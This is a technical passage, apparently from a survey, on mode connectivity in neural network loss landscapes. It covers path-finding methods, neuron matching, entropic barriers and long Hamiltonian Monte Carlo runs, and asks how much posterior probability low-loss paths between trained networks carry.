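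*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on the reliability of the curve search. It reports a flaw in the PyTorch code that Garipov and colleagues released, in which the training script uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. Corresponding layers of two VGG-16 networks trained this way had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98, compared with values near zero for networks trained from different seeds. When Tian and colleagues tried to connect two networks trained from different seeds, the training loss on the curve rose above 1.15.

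The failed attempt suggests that the method may work less reliably than the original table implies. It doesn't show that the 2018 results came from near-copies, because it involved only one pair of networks, and Garipov and colleagues report that they ran their curve-finding experiments in TensorFlow, not with the PyTorch script.

### The elastic-band method

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, minimise the highest loss on the path instead of the average:

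$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_{\gamma}\;\max_{t}\;L(\gamma(t)).$$

AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band) looks for a path whose maximum loss is as low as possible. This goal is closer to the definition of a loss barrier than minimizing the average loss, because a short spike determines the maximum but has little effect on the average. The method represents the path as a row of networks called pivots.

1. Place a few pivots at equal distances along the straight line between the two trained networks.
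2. Compute the loss gradient at each pivot $p_i$ and remove the part that points along the path. With $e_i$ as the unit vector along the path and $\eta$ as the step size, the update is

$$p_i\leftarrow p_i-\eta\left[\nabla L(p_i)-\bigl(\nabla L(p_i)\cdot e_i\bigr)e_i\right].$$

3. Space the pivots evenly again, and repeat the update for a thousand or more steps.
4. Measure the loss between neighbouring pivots. Insert a new pivot wherever the loss is well above what the neighbours would suggest, and go back to step 2.

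Removing the component of the gradient along the path stops the pivots from sliding down towards the two ends and leaving none on the highest part of the path.

A single run can still get stuck on a poor path, so Draxler and colleagues also connected pairs of networks through other networks. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.02 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.03, the combined path from A to C peaks at 0.03. For each architecture, they trained ten networks, connected nine of them to the tenth, and then replaced the worst connections with better ones between other pairs. Their published peak losses are averages over the connections that remained.

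For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest points of the paths between them. For a larger DenseNet, these averages were 0.0008 and 0.0046. Test error rose by at most half a percentage point for the deep networks on CIFAR-10. The trained networks were different classifiers, since at most 70% of the test images that one network misclassified were also misclassified by another.

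The barriers were larger on CIFAR-100, where the loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.04 to 0.30. They were also larger for small convolutional networks, but shrank as these networks became wider and, especially, deeper. This agrees with the theory that connections depend on spare capacity. But "essentially no barriers" refers to the average loss. Summed over 50,000 training images, the rise of 0.016 for ResNet-20 adds about 800 to the energy.

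Tian and colleagues ran the original AutoNEB code four times on pairs of ResNet-20 networks with its standard settings. The highest losses along the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65. Draxler and colleagues had warned that individual runs can fail, and their published averages exclude the worst paths. But even the best of the four runs had a peak loss 16 times the published average, and it's unclear whether selection alone can explain the gap.

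### Straight lines after matching neurons

Two networks may have similar neurons in a different order. Networks on the straight line between them then average unrelated neurons and compute neither function. The resulting barrier comes entirely from the likelihood, not the prior. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the squared length of their midpoint is half that of either one, so a Gaussian prior favours the midpoint over the ends.

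Reordering one network's neurons before interpolating may remove the barrier. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan summarise two studies of this idea in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023). In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that trained networks are linearly connected once one accounts for such reorderings. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed a practical method for matching neurons and found, across several architectures, that the loss surface often contains a single, nearly convex basin after matching.

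Consider a single layer with incoming weight matrices $W_A$ and $W_B$ in the two networks. The method looks for the permutation matrix $P$ that brings the second as close as possible to the first. Since

$$\lVert W_A-PW_B\rVert^2=\lVert W_A\rVert^2+\lVert W_B\rVert^2-2\langle P,\;W_AW_B^{\top}\rangle,$$

it only has to maximise the last inner product. This is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next, which makes the best joint choice computationally intractable. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore hold all the permutations fixed except one, find the best choice for that layer, move to another layer, and continue until nothing improves.

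In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) match neurons by their activity instead of their weights. They run a few thousand training images through both networks, pair the neurons whose outputs correlate most strongly, and then train a curve between the matched networks. They prove that a closely related matching reduces an upper bound on the average loss along the best curve. Reducing this bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, but it helps explain why matching should make the search easier.

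A path found after matching leads to a reordered copy of network B, which is as useful for prediction as B itself.

### Matching approximate posteriors

Rossi and colleagues apply the idea to distributions over weights. They use variational inference, which here gives every weight its own Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation. Two runs from different starts produce two approximate posteriors, $q_0$ and $q_1$. To move from one to the other, they change the means and standard deviations gradually:

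$$m_t=(1-t)\,m_0+t\,m_1,\qquad s_t=(1-t)\,s_0+t\,s_1.$$

The prediction at each step is an average over draws from the intermediate distribution. The barrier is the most that the log predictive likelihood falls below the straight line between its values at the two ends.

Mixing draws from $q_0$ and $q_1$ in changing proportions would hide the barrier, because a mixture never includes the weights between the two distributions. On CIFAR-10, the predictive likelihood of such mixtures stayed almost constant as the proportions changed.

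Their matching method works like the one for single networks but compares standard deviations as well as means. For one set of independent Gaussian weights, it minimises

$$\lVert m_0-Pm_1\rVert^2+\lVert s_0-Ps_1\rVert^2.$$

Rossi and colleagues found a barrier between every pair of approximate posteriors without matching. With matching, they found no noticeable barrier for networks with three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 still had a barrier close to zero. Wider networks generally had lower barriers, although for ResNet-20 only after matching. They left out random image alterations and batch normalisation, so their loss corresponds to a proper posterior.

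Rossi and colleagues also changed the prior's variance, which had no measurable effect on the barrier after matching. Without matching, broader priors gave lower barriers, whereas in the one-neuron example a tighter prior brought the modes together. However, the example concerns the drop in posterior density, while the experiment concerns predictions. They suspect that broad priors lead to overfitting, which makes it easier to find solutions with a low barrier but also a low likelihood.

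This experiment comes closer to the Bayesian question than finding a path between two trained networks does, but each approximation is still a single Gaussian around one mode. The experiment shows that two such approximations can be aligned, without measuring how much of the true posterior lies between them.

### Newer architectures and objectives

Tian and colleagues developed Low-Loss Path Finding (LLPF), a method that moves a network towards its target a few layers at a time.

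1. Move the selected layers a small step towards the target network, typically about a thousandth of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale each layer so that its weights have the same variance as at the start.
3. Train the network briefly until its loss falls below a chosen threshold or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.
4. Rescale again, record the weights as the next point on the path, and repeat. Add further layers in stages, usually from input to output.

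Rescaling counteracts the shrinkage that comes from averaging unrelated weights. It also keeps the penalty from a Gaussian prior nearly constant along the path. The average weight in a layer is close to zero, so fixing the variance nearly fixes the sum of squared weights, which determines the penalty. The path therefore avoids the very large weights that many of the theorems allow.

Tian and colleagues connected at least ten pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three main architectures: ResNet-18, a compact image transformer, and Deep Layer Aggregation (a convolutional design that merges features from many layers). The training loss stayed below 0.1 along these paths. For ResNet-18, the maximum loss along a path was usually about 0.04, and extra tuning and computation brought it below 0.006. Moving all the layers of ResNet-18 at once failed because the network got stuck at the loss barrier.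 The method also worked on newer convolutional networks such as MobileNet, ShuffleNet, EfficientNet and RegNet.

AutoNEB failed to connect one pair of compact transformers, while LLPF found a path with a maximum loss of about 0.3, well above its usual level. On the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose even though the training loss remained low. The search took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor and the equivalent of at least 3,500 passes through the training data, compared with 30 passes to train one of the endpoints.

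Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. Again, moving all the layers together worked less well. For the diffusion model, they paired layers from the two halves of the network, and for NanoCLIP they alternated between the image and text components. They also had to replace stochastic gradient descent with Adam.

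They connected one pair of diffusion models and one pair of NanoCLIP models. The highest training loss along the new path was 0.03 for the diffusion models and 0.09 for NanoCLIP, compared with 0.17 and 6.69 for AutoNEB. But the diffusion model's test loss rose to 0.15 along the new path, compared with about 0.04 at its end, and the generated images were generally worse between the endpoints. The results are also hard to interpret in terms of a posterior. NanoCLIP's loss for one photograph depends on the other examples in the batch, so the total loss is not a sum of separate log-likelihoods.

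In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined neuron matching with a path that has a trainable bend to connect language models. They trained small GPT-2 models, with about 30 or 50 million weights, on five text collections. They trained some with AdamW, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, and others with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole and spreads its updates more evenly over different directions.

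Between models trained with the same optimiser, barriers in validation loss were 0.18 to 0.45 on straight lines and 0.01 to 0.06 on the matched, bent path. A path also connected an AdamW model with a validation loss of 3.51 to a Muon model with a loss of 3.48, and the highest loss that Zhang and colleagues report along it is 3.55. The weight matrices changed gradually from the pattern typical of AdamW to that typical of Muon, so the path passed through models that neither optimiser would normally produce.

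A barrier of 0.05 may still be very large for a posterior, because the loss is averaged over tokens (roughly, words or parts of words). Each model processed about 983 million tokens. If these were all distinct and the training loss rose as much as the validation loss, the energy would rise by about 49 million.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, any two zero-loss solutions within a given weight limit are joined by a zero-loss path that stays within the limit. One version limits the sum of squared weights in each layer, which also limits the penalty from a Gaussian prior along the path. The required width depends on the number of on/off patterns a neuron can have across the training examples, which is usually huge.

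Narrow networks can have zero-loss solutions that no low-loss path connects. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset for a network with two hidden neurons on which AdamW and Muon favour zero-loss solutions in separate regions. Every path between these regions reaches a squared-error loss of at least 1/2.

### From an optimised path to a posterior

Garipov and colleagues suggested that Markov chain methods might use these paths as bridges between modes. The searches give only limited support for that idea because they optimise the path. Training moves the bend to wherever the loss is lowest, and LLPF retrains the network at every step until the loss is acceptable. The low loss is therefore partly a result of the procedure, which shows that the network can reach its target while the loss is kept acceptable. A few successful paths are not enough to establish how common such paths are or how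 wide the low-loss region around them is, and a sampler's chance of entering that region depends on its width.

The searches are also given a target set of weights. LLPF moves towards its target at every step and still needs thousands of passes through the data. An ordinary Markov chain has no target, but it does not have to follow the same path, so the number of passes a search needs is a poor estimate of how long a sampler would take.

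Path searches usually connect trained networks, which have lower training losses than typical posterior draws. This difference matters less for whether a path exists, because one can follow the gradient downhill from a posterior draw to a mode without raising the energy. If a low-energy path connects the modes reached from two draws, that path and the two descents together connect the draws. But these modes may differ from the ones that ordinary training finds, which are almost the only ones that path searches have tested.

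## How much posterior probability a low-loss path carries

A path search usually counts as successful if the training loss stays within a few hundredths of its value at the ends. This criterion is too loose for a posterior sampler, which visits each part of the path in proportion to the posterior probability there. That probability depends on small differences in loss along the path and on the width of the low-loss region around it.

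### From loss differences to posterior odds

The posterior density is proportional to $\exp(-nL)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss. With 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.001 in $L$ lowers the log density by 50. On the bent path that Garipov and colleagues found between two VGG-16 networks, the loss rises from 0.04 to at most 0.045. If this loss defined an exact posterior, the log density would fall by about 250, and the density by a factor of roughly $10^{109}$. The density would stay within a factor of ten only if the average loss varied by no more than 0.00005.

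These odds compare single points, but the probability comes from the region of weight space around the path. If that region is broad, a chain may still visit it despite a drop of 250 along the centre. A path of constant density may hold very little probability if the region around it is narrow.

### Integrating over the width

Consider a model with two weights, where $y$ measures the position along the path and $x$ the distance to one side. The energy is constant on the path and rises quadratically beside it:

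$$U(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2.$$

The curvature $g(y)$ describes how steep the sides are. Dividing the energy by a temperature $T$ makes it possible to treat noisier or less noisy processes with the same formula, and the ordinary posterior has $T=1$. The probability at position $y$ is the integral over the sideways direction:

$$p(y)\propto\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\left(-\frac{g(y)\,x^2}{2T}\right)dx=\sqrt{\frac{2\pi T}{g(y)}}\;\propto\;g(y)^{-1/2}.$$

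If the curvature is 1 at the ends and 100 in the middle, the middle is ten times narrower and holds a tenth as much probability per unit of length. A Markov chain would still cross it often.

A network has a huge number of sideways directions, however, and their widths multiply. With curvatures $g_1,\dots,g_k$ in $k$ perpendicular directions,

$$p(y)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{k}g_i(y)^{-1/2}.$$

The product of the curvatures is the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, restricted to those directions. *From Global to Local* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for sampling near a single solution, uses the same inverse square root of a determinant for the volume of low-loss weights around an ordinary minimum. If the curvature doubles in 1,000 directions, the probability falls by a factor of $2^{500}$, or about $3\times10^{150}$, even though the loss on the path doesn't change.

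A chain would rarely enter the narrow part of the path because it can only do so when it happens to be close to the centre in all the narrowing directions at once. Suppose the curvature in 100 directions rises from 1 near the end of the path to 100 in the middle. Near the end, a typical draw at $T=1$ is about 1 away from the centre in each direction, which gives a sideways energy of about 50. The same displacements in the middle would give an energy of about 5,000.

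Loss and width fit on one scale if the width term joins the energy:

$$F(y)=U(\gamma(y))+\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln g_i(y),\qquad p(y)\propto e^{-F(y)/T}.$$

Physicists call $F$ a free energy. At $T=1$, doubling the curvature in 1,000 directions raises $F$ by 347, as much as a rise of 0.007 in the average loss over 50,000 examples. Greater width along a path can also lower $F$. On the ResNet-20 paths of Draxler and colleagues, energy rose by about 800 on average. Halving the curvature in about 2,300 of the roughly 270,000 directions in weight space would cancel that rise.

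The curvatures in this formula are those of the full energy, including the prior. If the average negative log-likelihood has curvature $h_i$ in some direction, the energy has curvature $nh_i+1/\tau^2$. In a direction that the data do not constrain, the Gaussian prior alone sets the width, so the width is the same all along the path. A rise in the curvature of the loss noticeably changes the width only where $nh_i$ is comparable to or larger than $1/\tau^2$.

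### Energetic and entropic barriers

*Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions* (2020) distinguishes two obstacles to a Markov chain. An energetic barrier is a region of low density between modes. An entropic barrier is a narrow, possibly twisted ridge that is the only connection between two regions of high probability. The density on the ridge can be high, but the ridge holds little probability, and a chain inside it moves like a random walk. Chains on either side of such a barrier often give different results, which produces a large R-hat.

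Raising the temperature flattens an energetic barrier because the chain then accepts larger rises in energy. It does not remove the entropic barrier in the quadratic model, because all the widths grow by the same factor $\sqrt T$ and the middle remains just as improbable relative to the ends.

Even when a high-dimensional posterior has a single peak, a chain from a poor starting point can take exponentially long to reach it, as Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022) show in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*. The energy may be lowest at the peak, but the much larger volume elsewhere holds the chain back. So even a proof that all good solutions belong to one connected region would not guarantee that a sampler can explore it.

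Connected solutions can also be a tiny minority. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. Almost all of its solutions are isolated, but some form chains in which each solution differs only slightly from the next. A random draw from all solutions would almost always give an isolated one, even though a search that moves through neighbouring solutions would find the connected ones. The result does not apply directly to ordinary networks, which have continuous weights, but it shows that connected solutions are not necessarily probable.

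### Curvature between trained image classifiers

The clearest evidence of entropic barriers in real networks comes from Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab's *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026). They trained Wide ResNet-16-4 classifiers on CIFAR-10, connected them using the elastic-band method AutoNEB, and measured the curvature along the paths. The curvature rose away from the ends, even where the loss was nearly flat.

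The full Hessian of such a network is too large to compute, so the researchers estimated curvature from the Fisher information matrix, which they could build from gradients of the log-likelihood. The two matrices coincide at a minimum of the loss, but the estimate is less exact between the endpoints of a path, where the loss may still have a slope.

They then tested whether the extra curvature affects training. In the two-weight model, the slope of the energy along the path is $\tfrac12 g'(y)x^2$. It vanishes on the path itself, but on either side of it, gradient descent moves towards lower curvature. The noise in stochastic gradient descent keeps pushing the network off the path, so this small push keeps coming back. For noise at temperature $T$, the average of $x^2$ is $T/g$, and the average force along the path is

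$$-\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{d\ln g(y)}{dy}.$$

This is the downhill slope of the width term in the free energy. (At least one version of the paper by Di Carlo and colleagues prints the potential as $T\ln g$, without the factor of one half. The force then has the same direction but twice the size.)

To observe the drift without losing the path, Di Carlo and colleagues used a modified form of gradient descent:

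1. Start with a network at a point inside the path.
2. Take several ordinary steps of stochastic gradient descent, 15 in the main experiment.
3. Move the network to the closest point on the path, and go back to step 2.

Returning to the path after every single step would have removed the sideways displacement, and the force along with it.

The networks drifted back to the ends of the path, and they did so faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make training noisier. The drift time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Training with momentum or Adam strengthened the effect. The drift could even move a network toward higher loss, so a small loss barrier on the path cannot explain all of it.

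In a separate experiment, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several copies of ResNet-20 on the same sequence of examples up to some epoch, then gave each copy its own sequence until the end. Later splits gave lower loss barriers on the straight line between the finished networks, which agrees with earlier work on linear mode connectivity. The curvature also peaked between the networks, and this peak remained for later splits, even when the loss barrier had mostly disappeared. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. A straight line with almost constant loss can therefore still pass through a narrower region.

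Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that entropic barriers matter more than energetic ones late in training. They measure each barrier as the ratio of the highest value on the line to the lowest, using the loss for the energetic barrier and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for the entropic one. These ratios do not measure posterior odds. If the average loss doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the log posterior over 50,000 examples falls by 50. If the largest eigenvalue quadruples and nothing else changes, it falls by only 0.7. The entropic barrier could still be far larger than the energetic one, but only if the curvature rises in many directions, which the largest eigenvalue can't show because it measures curvature in a single direction.

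### Gradient noise is not posterior sampling

The drift experiments concern stochastic gradient descent, whose noise differs from that of a posterior sampler. Gradient noise tends to be stronger in directions of high curvature. If its variance is proportional to $g$ in the two-weight model, then for small learning rates the typical sideways displacement does not shrink as the curvature rises, whereas at a fixed temperature it would. The average force is then proportional to $g'$ instead of $g'/g$. It still points towards flatter regions, but we cannot use the speed of the drift to determine how much posterior probability the middle of the path holds.

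Training also keeps a network much closer to the path than posterior sampling would. At the distances that matter for the posterior, the loss may not rise quadratically away from the path. The determinant formula fails if there is no prior and some curvatures are zero, as they are when the network has unused neurons.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a more general rule. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is at most $c$ above it scales roughly as

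$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}.$$

With a broad prior and $n$ training examples, the posterior probability near a minimum scales roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient equals half the number of weights if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, and it is smaller if some directions are flat. If two regions have equal loss but their coefficients differ by 10, their probabilities can differ by a factor of about $10^{47}$ with 50,000 examples. A path search that records only the loss would not detect this difference.

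The coefficient describes a minimum, but many points inside a path are not minima. The same paper avoids this problem by measuring the volume of nearby weights that make similar predictions, whatever their loss. This method gives a reasonable estimate from a few samples, whereas the usual estimators of $\lambda$ need long sampling runs, so it would suit comparing the middle of a path with its ends.

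Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measured volume farther from a solution. They averaged $\exp(-100L)$ over all weights at a fixed distance $r$ from a trained network, where $L$ is the loss including a small weight penalty. Random sampling would almost always miss the few directions that keep the loss low, so they used sequential Monte Carlo, which guides a population of samples towards these directions in stages. Their networks had about 2,500 weights and 512 training examples.

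Relative to the size of the shell, the low-loss volume shrank fastest over an inner range of distances and much more slowly farther out. The inner shrinkage was stronger on datasets in which neighbouring examples often had different labels. Bae and Jeong could not have found this pattern from the curvature at the centre. However, they measured the regions around individual trained networks, not a path between two of them. They also multiplied the average loss by 100 instead of the 512 that the posterior for their data would use, so their distribution is broader than the posterior.

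### Wider routes

AutoNEB minimises the maximum loss regardless of width. So the curvature along the path it finds is an unreliable guide to the widest available path, which matters most for sampling.

A search that rewards width does find wider paths. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, replace the loss at each point of a trainable curve with the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of that point:

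$$\min_{\theta}\int_0^1\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L\bigl(\gamma_\theta(t)+\epsilon\bigr)\,dt.$$

A step of length $\rho=0.05$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest approximates the inner maximum. The gradient at the new position then determines how to adjust the curve.

For a pair of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, they measured how much the loss could rise within that distance. On an ordinary low-loss curve, the rise was 0.69 at the midpoint and averaged 0.35 over the whole curve. On the curve they trained for flatness, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. Both curves had the same endpoints, so the ordinary curve was narrow partly because of how the search chose it.

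Sharpness still peaked at the midpoint of the flatter curve. This fits the pattern Di Carlo and colleagues found, although Calatrava and colleagues tested only one pair of networks per architecture. Their measure also depends only on the steepest direction. If the loss is quadratic in that direction, halving the rise widens the posterior along it by a factor of only 1.4, and the change in total volume is unknown.

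Low-loss paths can also merge into regions with many dimensions. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) joins trained networks through several connecting points. These points form the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in more dimensions, and any point inside it can serve as the bend of a low-loss path. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the simplexes kept a substantial volume with up to ten connecting points, but the volume collapsed with an eleventh. The low-loss region therefore has at least ten dimensions. Ten is few for a network with millions of weights, but the method finds only flat-sided regions, and a curved region could extend in many more directions.

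The number of routes also matters, because their probabilities add up. A single layer of 128 tanh neurons gives every solution about $10^{254}$ equivalent copies. Suppose a separate route led from one mode to each copy of another, and each route had only $2^{-500}$ times the probability of the starting mode. Together, the routes would still have far more probability than that mode. Real routes may overlap or be much narrower, so this is not an estimate for an actual network. Still, because there may be so many routes, even an exact measurement of one path could not establish that a mode is isolated.

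### A test with a sampler

In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) ran a sampler on a network small enough to study in detail. It had 50 hidden ReLU neurons, each with its own 20 inputs, giving 1,000 trainable weights, and its output weights were fixed. Because no two neurons shared an input, reordering them could not create equivalent copies of a solution. The training data were random inputs with random labels.

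With 1,800 examples, the network was close to the limit of what gradient descent could fit without errors. Zambon and colleagues started Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from several zero-error solutions and varied the temperature. At $T=0.018$, the chains were trapped near their starting points. Draws within each chain were almost identical, with cosine similarities near 1, while draws from different chains had similarities of about 0.63.

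Low-loss paths between these solutions existed, although an ordinary sampler failed to find them. The researchers found them by running two chains from different solutions and adding a penalty whenever the distance between the chains exceeded the smallest distance reached so far. The penalty stopped the chains from drifting apart again but did not pull them together. The chains met without crossing a significant energy barrier, and the network classified every training example correctly along the whole path. Straight lines between the same solutions had high barriers.

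The trapping disappeared at higher temperatures. Zambon and colleagues found sampling easy between about $T=0.18$ and $T=180$, and at $T=18$ draws from different chains were as similar to each other as draws from the same chain. This range includes the ordinary posterior, which is at $T=1$ because they define the energy as a sum over the training examples. The trapped chains were sampling a much colder distribution, concentrated on weights that fit the data unusually well. With only 200 examples, far fewer than the number of weights, the researchers saw no trapping at any temperature they tried.

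The freely moving chains also stayed away from the central region where the low-loss paths met. At $T=18$, their draws had an average similarity of only 0.58 to the networks in that region, whereas the most central of those networks had similarities of about 0.90 to one another. Zambon and colleagues describe the centre as entropically unfavourable, because it has low energy but too little volume to attract the sampler. The chains moved between parts of weight space through weights with a higher loss, which are far more numerous.

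## What long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs show

In the small network that Zambon and colleagues studied, a sampler at ordinary temperature moved freely through weight space. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) carried out the most thorough test on networks of practical size. They ran several very long chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and checked whether the chains agreed, rather than searching for low-loss paths.

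### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the energy $U(w)$. The particle has a momentum $m$, with one component for each weight, and its total energy is

$$H(w,m)=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

One iteration works like this:

1. Draw a new momentum at random, with each component from a standard Gaussian distribution.
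2. Follow the particle for a fixed number of small "leapfrog" steps. With step size $\delta$, each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half:

$$m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\delta m,\qquad m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

3. Compare the total energy at the end, $H(w',m')$, with the total at the start. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\{1,\exp(-[H(w',m')-H(w,m)])\}$, and otherwise keep the old ones.
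4. Record the weights, discard the momentum and go back to step 1.

An exact simulation would keep the total energy constant, so the chain would accept every move. The leapfrog steps introduce a small error, which the accept-or-reject step corrects. Momentum carries the particle in a consistent direction, so one iteration can move it much further than a random proposal could go without ending at useless weights.

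However, momentum doesn't remove barriers. In the one-neuron example with low noise, the energy rises by 49 between the two peaks of the posterior. A particle at one peak needs at least that much kinetic energy to reach the other, and a random momentum supplies it about once in $2\times10^{21}$ draws. A large network has far more kinetic energy in total, about half a unit per weight, but this energy is spread over all directions, and very little of it helps the particle cross any particular barrier.

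The user has to choose the trajectory length, which is the number of steps times the step size. Izmailov and colleagues set it to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were a Gaussian with that standard deviation in every direction, the particle would complete a quarter of an oscillation and its final position would depend only on the random momentum. The real posterior has a more complicated shape, but most weights turned out to have a standard deviation close to the prior's.

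The No-U-Turn Sampler is a version of HMC that tunes the step size and sets the trajectory length by stopping when the particle starts to turn back. Sommer and colleagues found that in small fully connected networks it worked much better than HMC with fixed settings, whose chains beat a linear model in only 1% of their experiments.

### The 2021 experiment

Izmailov and colleagues mainly studied ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They also sampled a text classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

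They replaced the standard image classifier's batch normalisation with filter response normalisation (FRN), which processes each image independently. Batch normalisation prevents the log-likelihood from being a sum of separate terms for the training examples. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which raised the acceptance rate.

The long HMC runs did not use data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, for two reasons. Augmentation would make the energy and its gradient change randomly each time the sampler computed them, and HMC needs exact energy differences to decide whether to accept a move. Averaging over the alterations would remove the randomness, but the result would not be the log-likelihood of a clearly defined model.

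Whether lowering the posterior temperature improves accuracy also depends on augmentation. Izmailov's team compared a temperature of 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, with a temperature of 0.1. They used code from Wenzel and colleagues, who had found that the ordinary posterior predicted poorly. With augmentation and batch normalisation, the lower temperature raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, it reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. The pattern was the same when FRN replaced batch normalisation.

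For CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size was 0.00001, so each draw took 70,248 leapfrog steps. A larger step size would have required less computation, but in a test of 50 iterations, increasing it tenfold reduced the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

Each leapfrog step uses the gradient over the whole training set, so Izmailov and colleagues divided the data among 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that every TPU received the same number. Even with this hardware, one draw took about an hour.

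They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. This took the equivalent of over 60 million epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 500 for an ordinary network in the same study. For IMDB, they kept 400 draws from each of three chains, with 24,836 leapfrog steps per draw.

The table compares HMC on CIFAR-10 with three methods that need less computation. One of these, a cyclical sampler, estimates gradients from small batches of data and repeatedly raises and lowers its step size. "Agreement" is the share of images for which a method's top prediction matches HMC's. For HMC, agreement is between one chain and the other two combined. The corrupted images are test images altered in 16 ways. All figures are percentages.

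| Method | Accuracy, test images | Agreement, test images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Cyclical sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

### Signs that the chains could move

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. In Izmailov and colleagues' formula, with three chains of 240 draws, an R-hat of 1.1 means that the variance of the chain means is about 8% of the variance within a chain. Chains with only 13 independent draws each would differ by about that much by chance. So for most predictions, one chain produced nearly the full range of values that all three produced together.

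When the researchers divided a fixed amount of computation among two or three chains instead of using it all for one, accuracy and log-likelihood improved only slightly. If each chain had been stuck among a few similar networks, the extra starting points should have helped much more.

The researchers also plotted the posterior density on the plane through three draws from one chain, the 1st, 51st and 101st after warm-up. Each draw lay on what looked like a separate peak. A Gaussian posterior would show a single peak, because the midpoint between two typical draws would have a higher density than either. The chain was therefore exploring a region with a much more complicated shape.

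The peaks could be connected despite the low density between them in the plane, which shows only two of roughly 270,000 dimensions. The HMC chain moved from one apparent peak to the next, presumably by a route outside the plane.

In a smaller test, two chains sampled a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on 120 data points. The two chains gave almost identical predictions, including the wide uncertainty far from the data.

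### A stronger form of mode connectivity

Izmailov and colleagues infer from these results that the posterior contains connected regions with many different functions. They argue that a single chain produces varied predictions even though it is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes. They suggest a stronger version of mode connectivity, in which Monte Carlo methods can use at least some of the paths between modes to explore the posterior efficiently.

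The argument is convincing for the draws within one chain. A leapfrog step changes a typical weight by only about 0.00001, so the particle cannot jump across a wide region of low density, and its trajectory is an almost continuous path between the draws. But the study did not compute a low-loss path between any two draws or show how the loss varied along the trajectories. Conservation of energy limits the loss only loosely, because the particle has about 135,000 units of kinetic energy and could in principle climb far above the barriers that path searches report.

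It is less clear whether the chain travels between modes. If the posterior consists of many separate regions that each contain the same wide range of functions, as regions that differ only in the order of the hidden units do, the predictions alone can't show whether the chain moves between regions or explores one thoroughly.

The chains had not mixed completely in weight space. R-hat was low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over those weights. The density plots also looked more regular and symmetric for draws from three chains than for draws from one, whereas with perfect mixing they would look alike. The two kinds of plot were more similar on IMDB, which suggests better mixing there.

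Even the low R-hat values are weak evidence that the chains moved between modes. Many weights hardly affect the fit, so their posterior is close to the prior. These weights can have an R-hat near 1 even if the important weights in each chain never leave one region.

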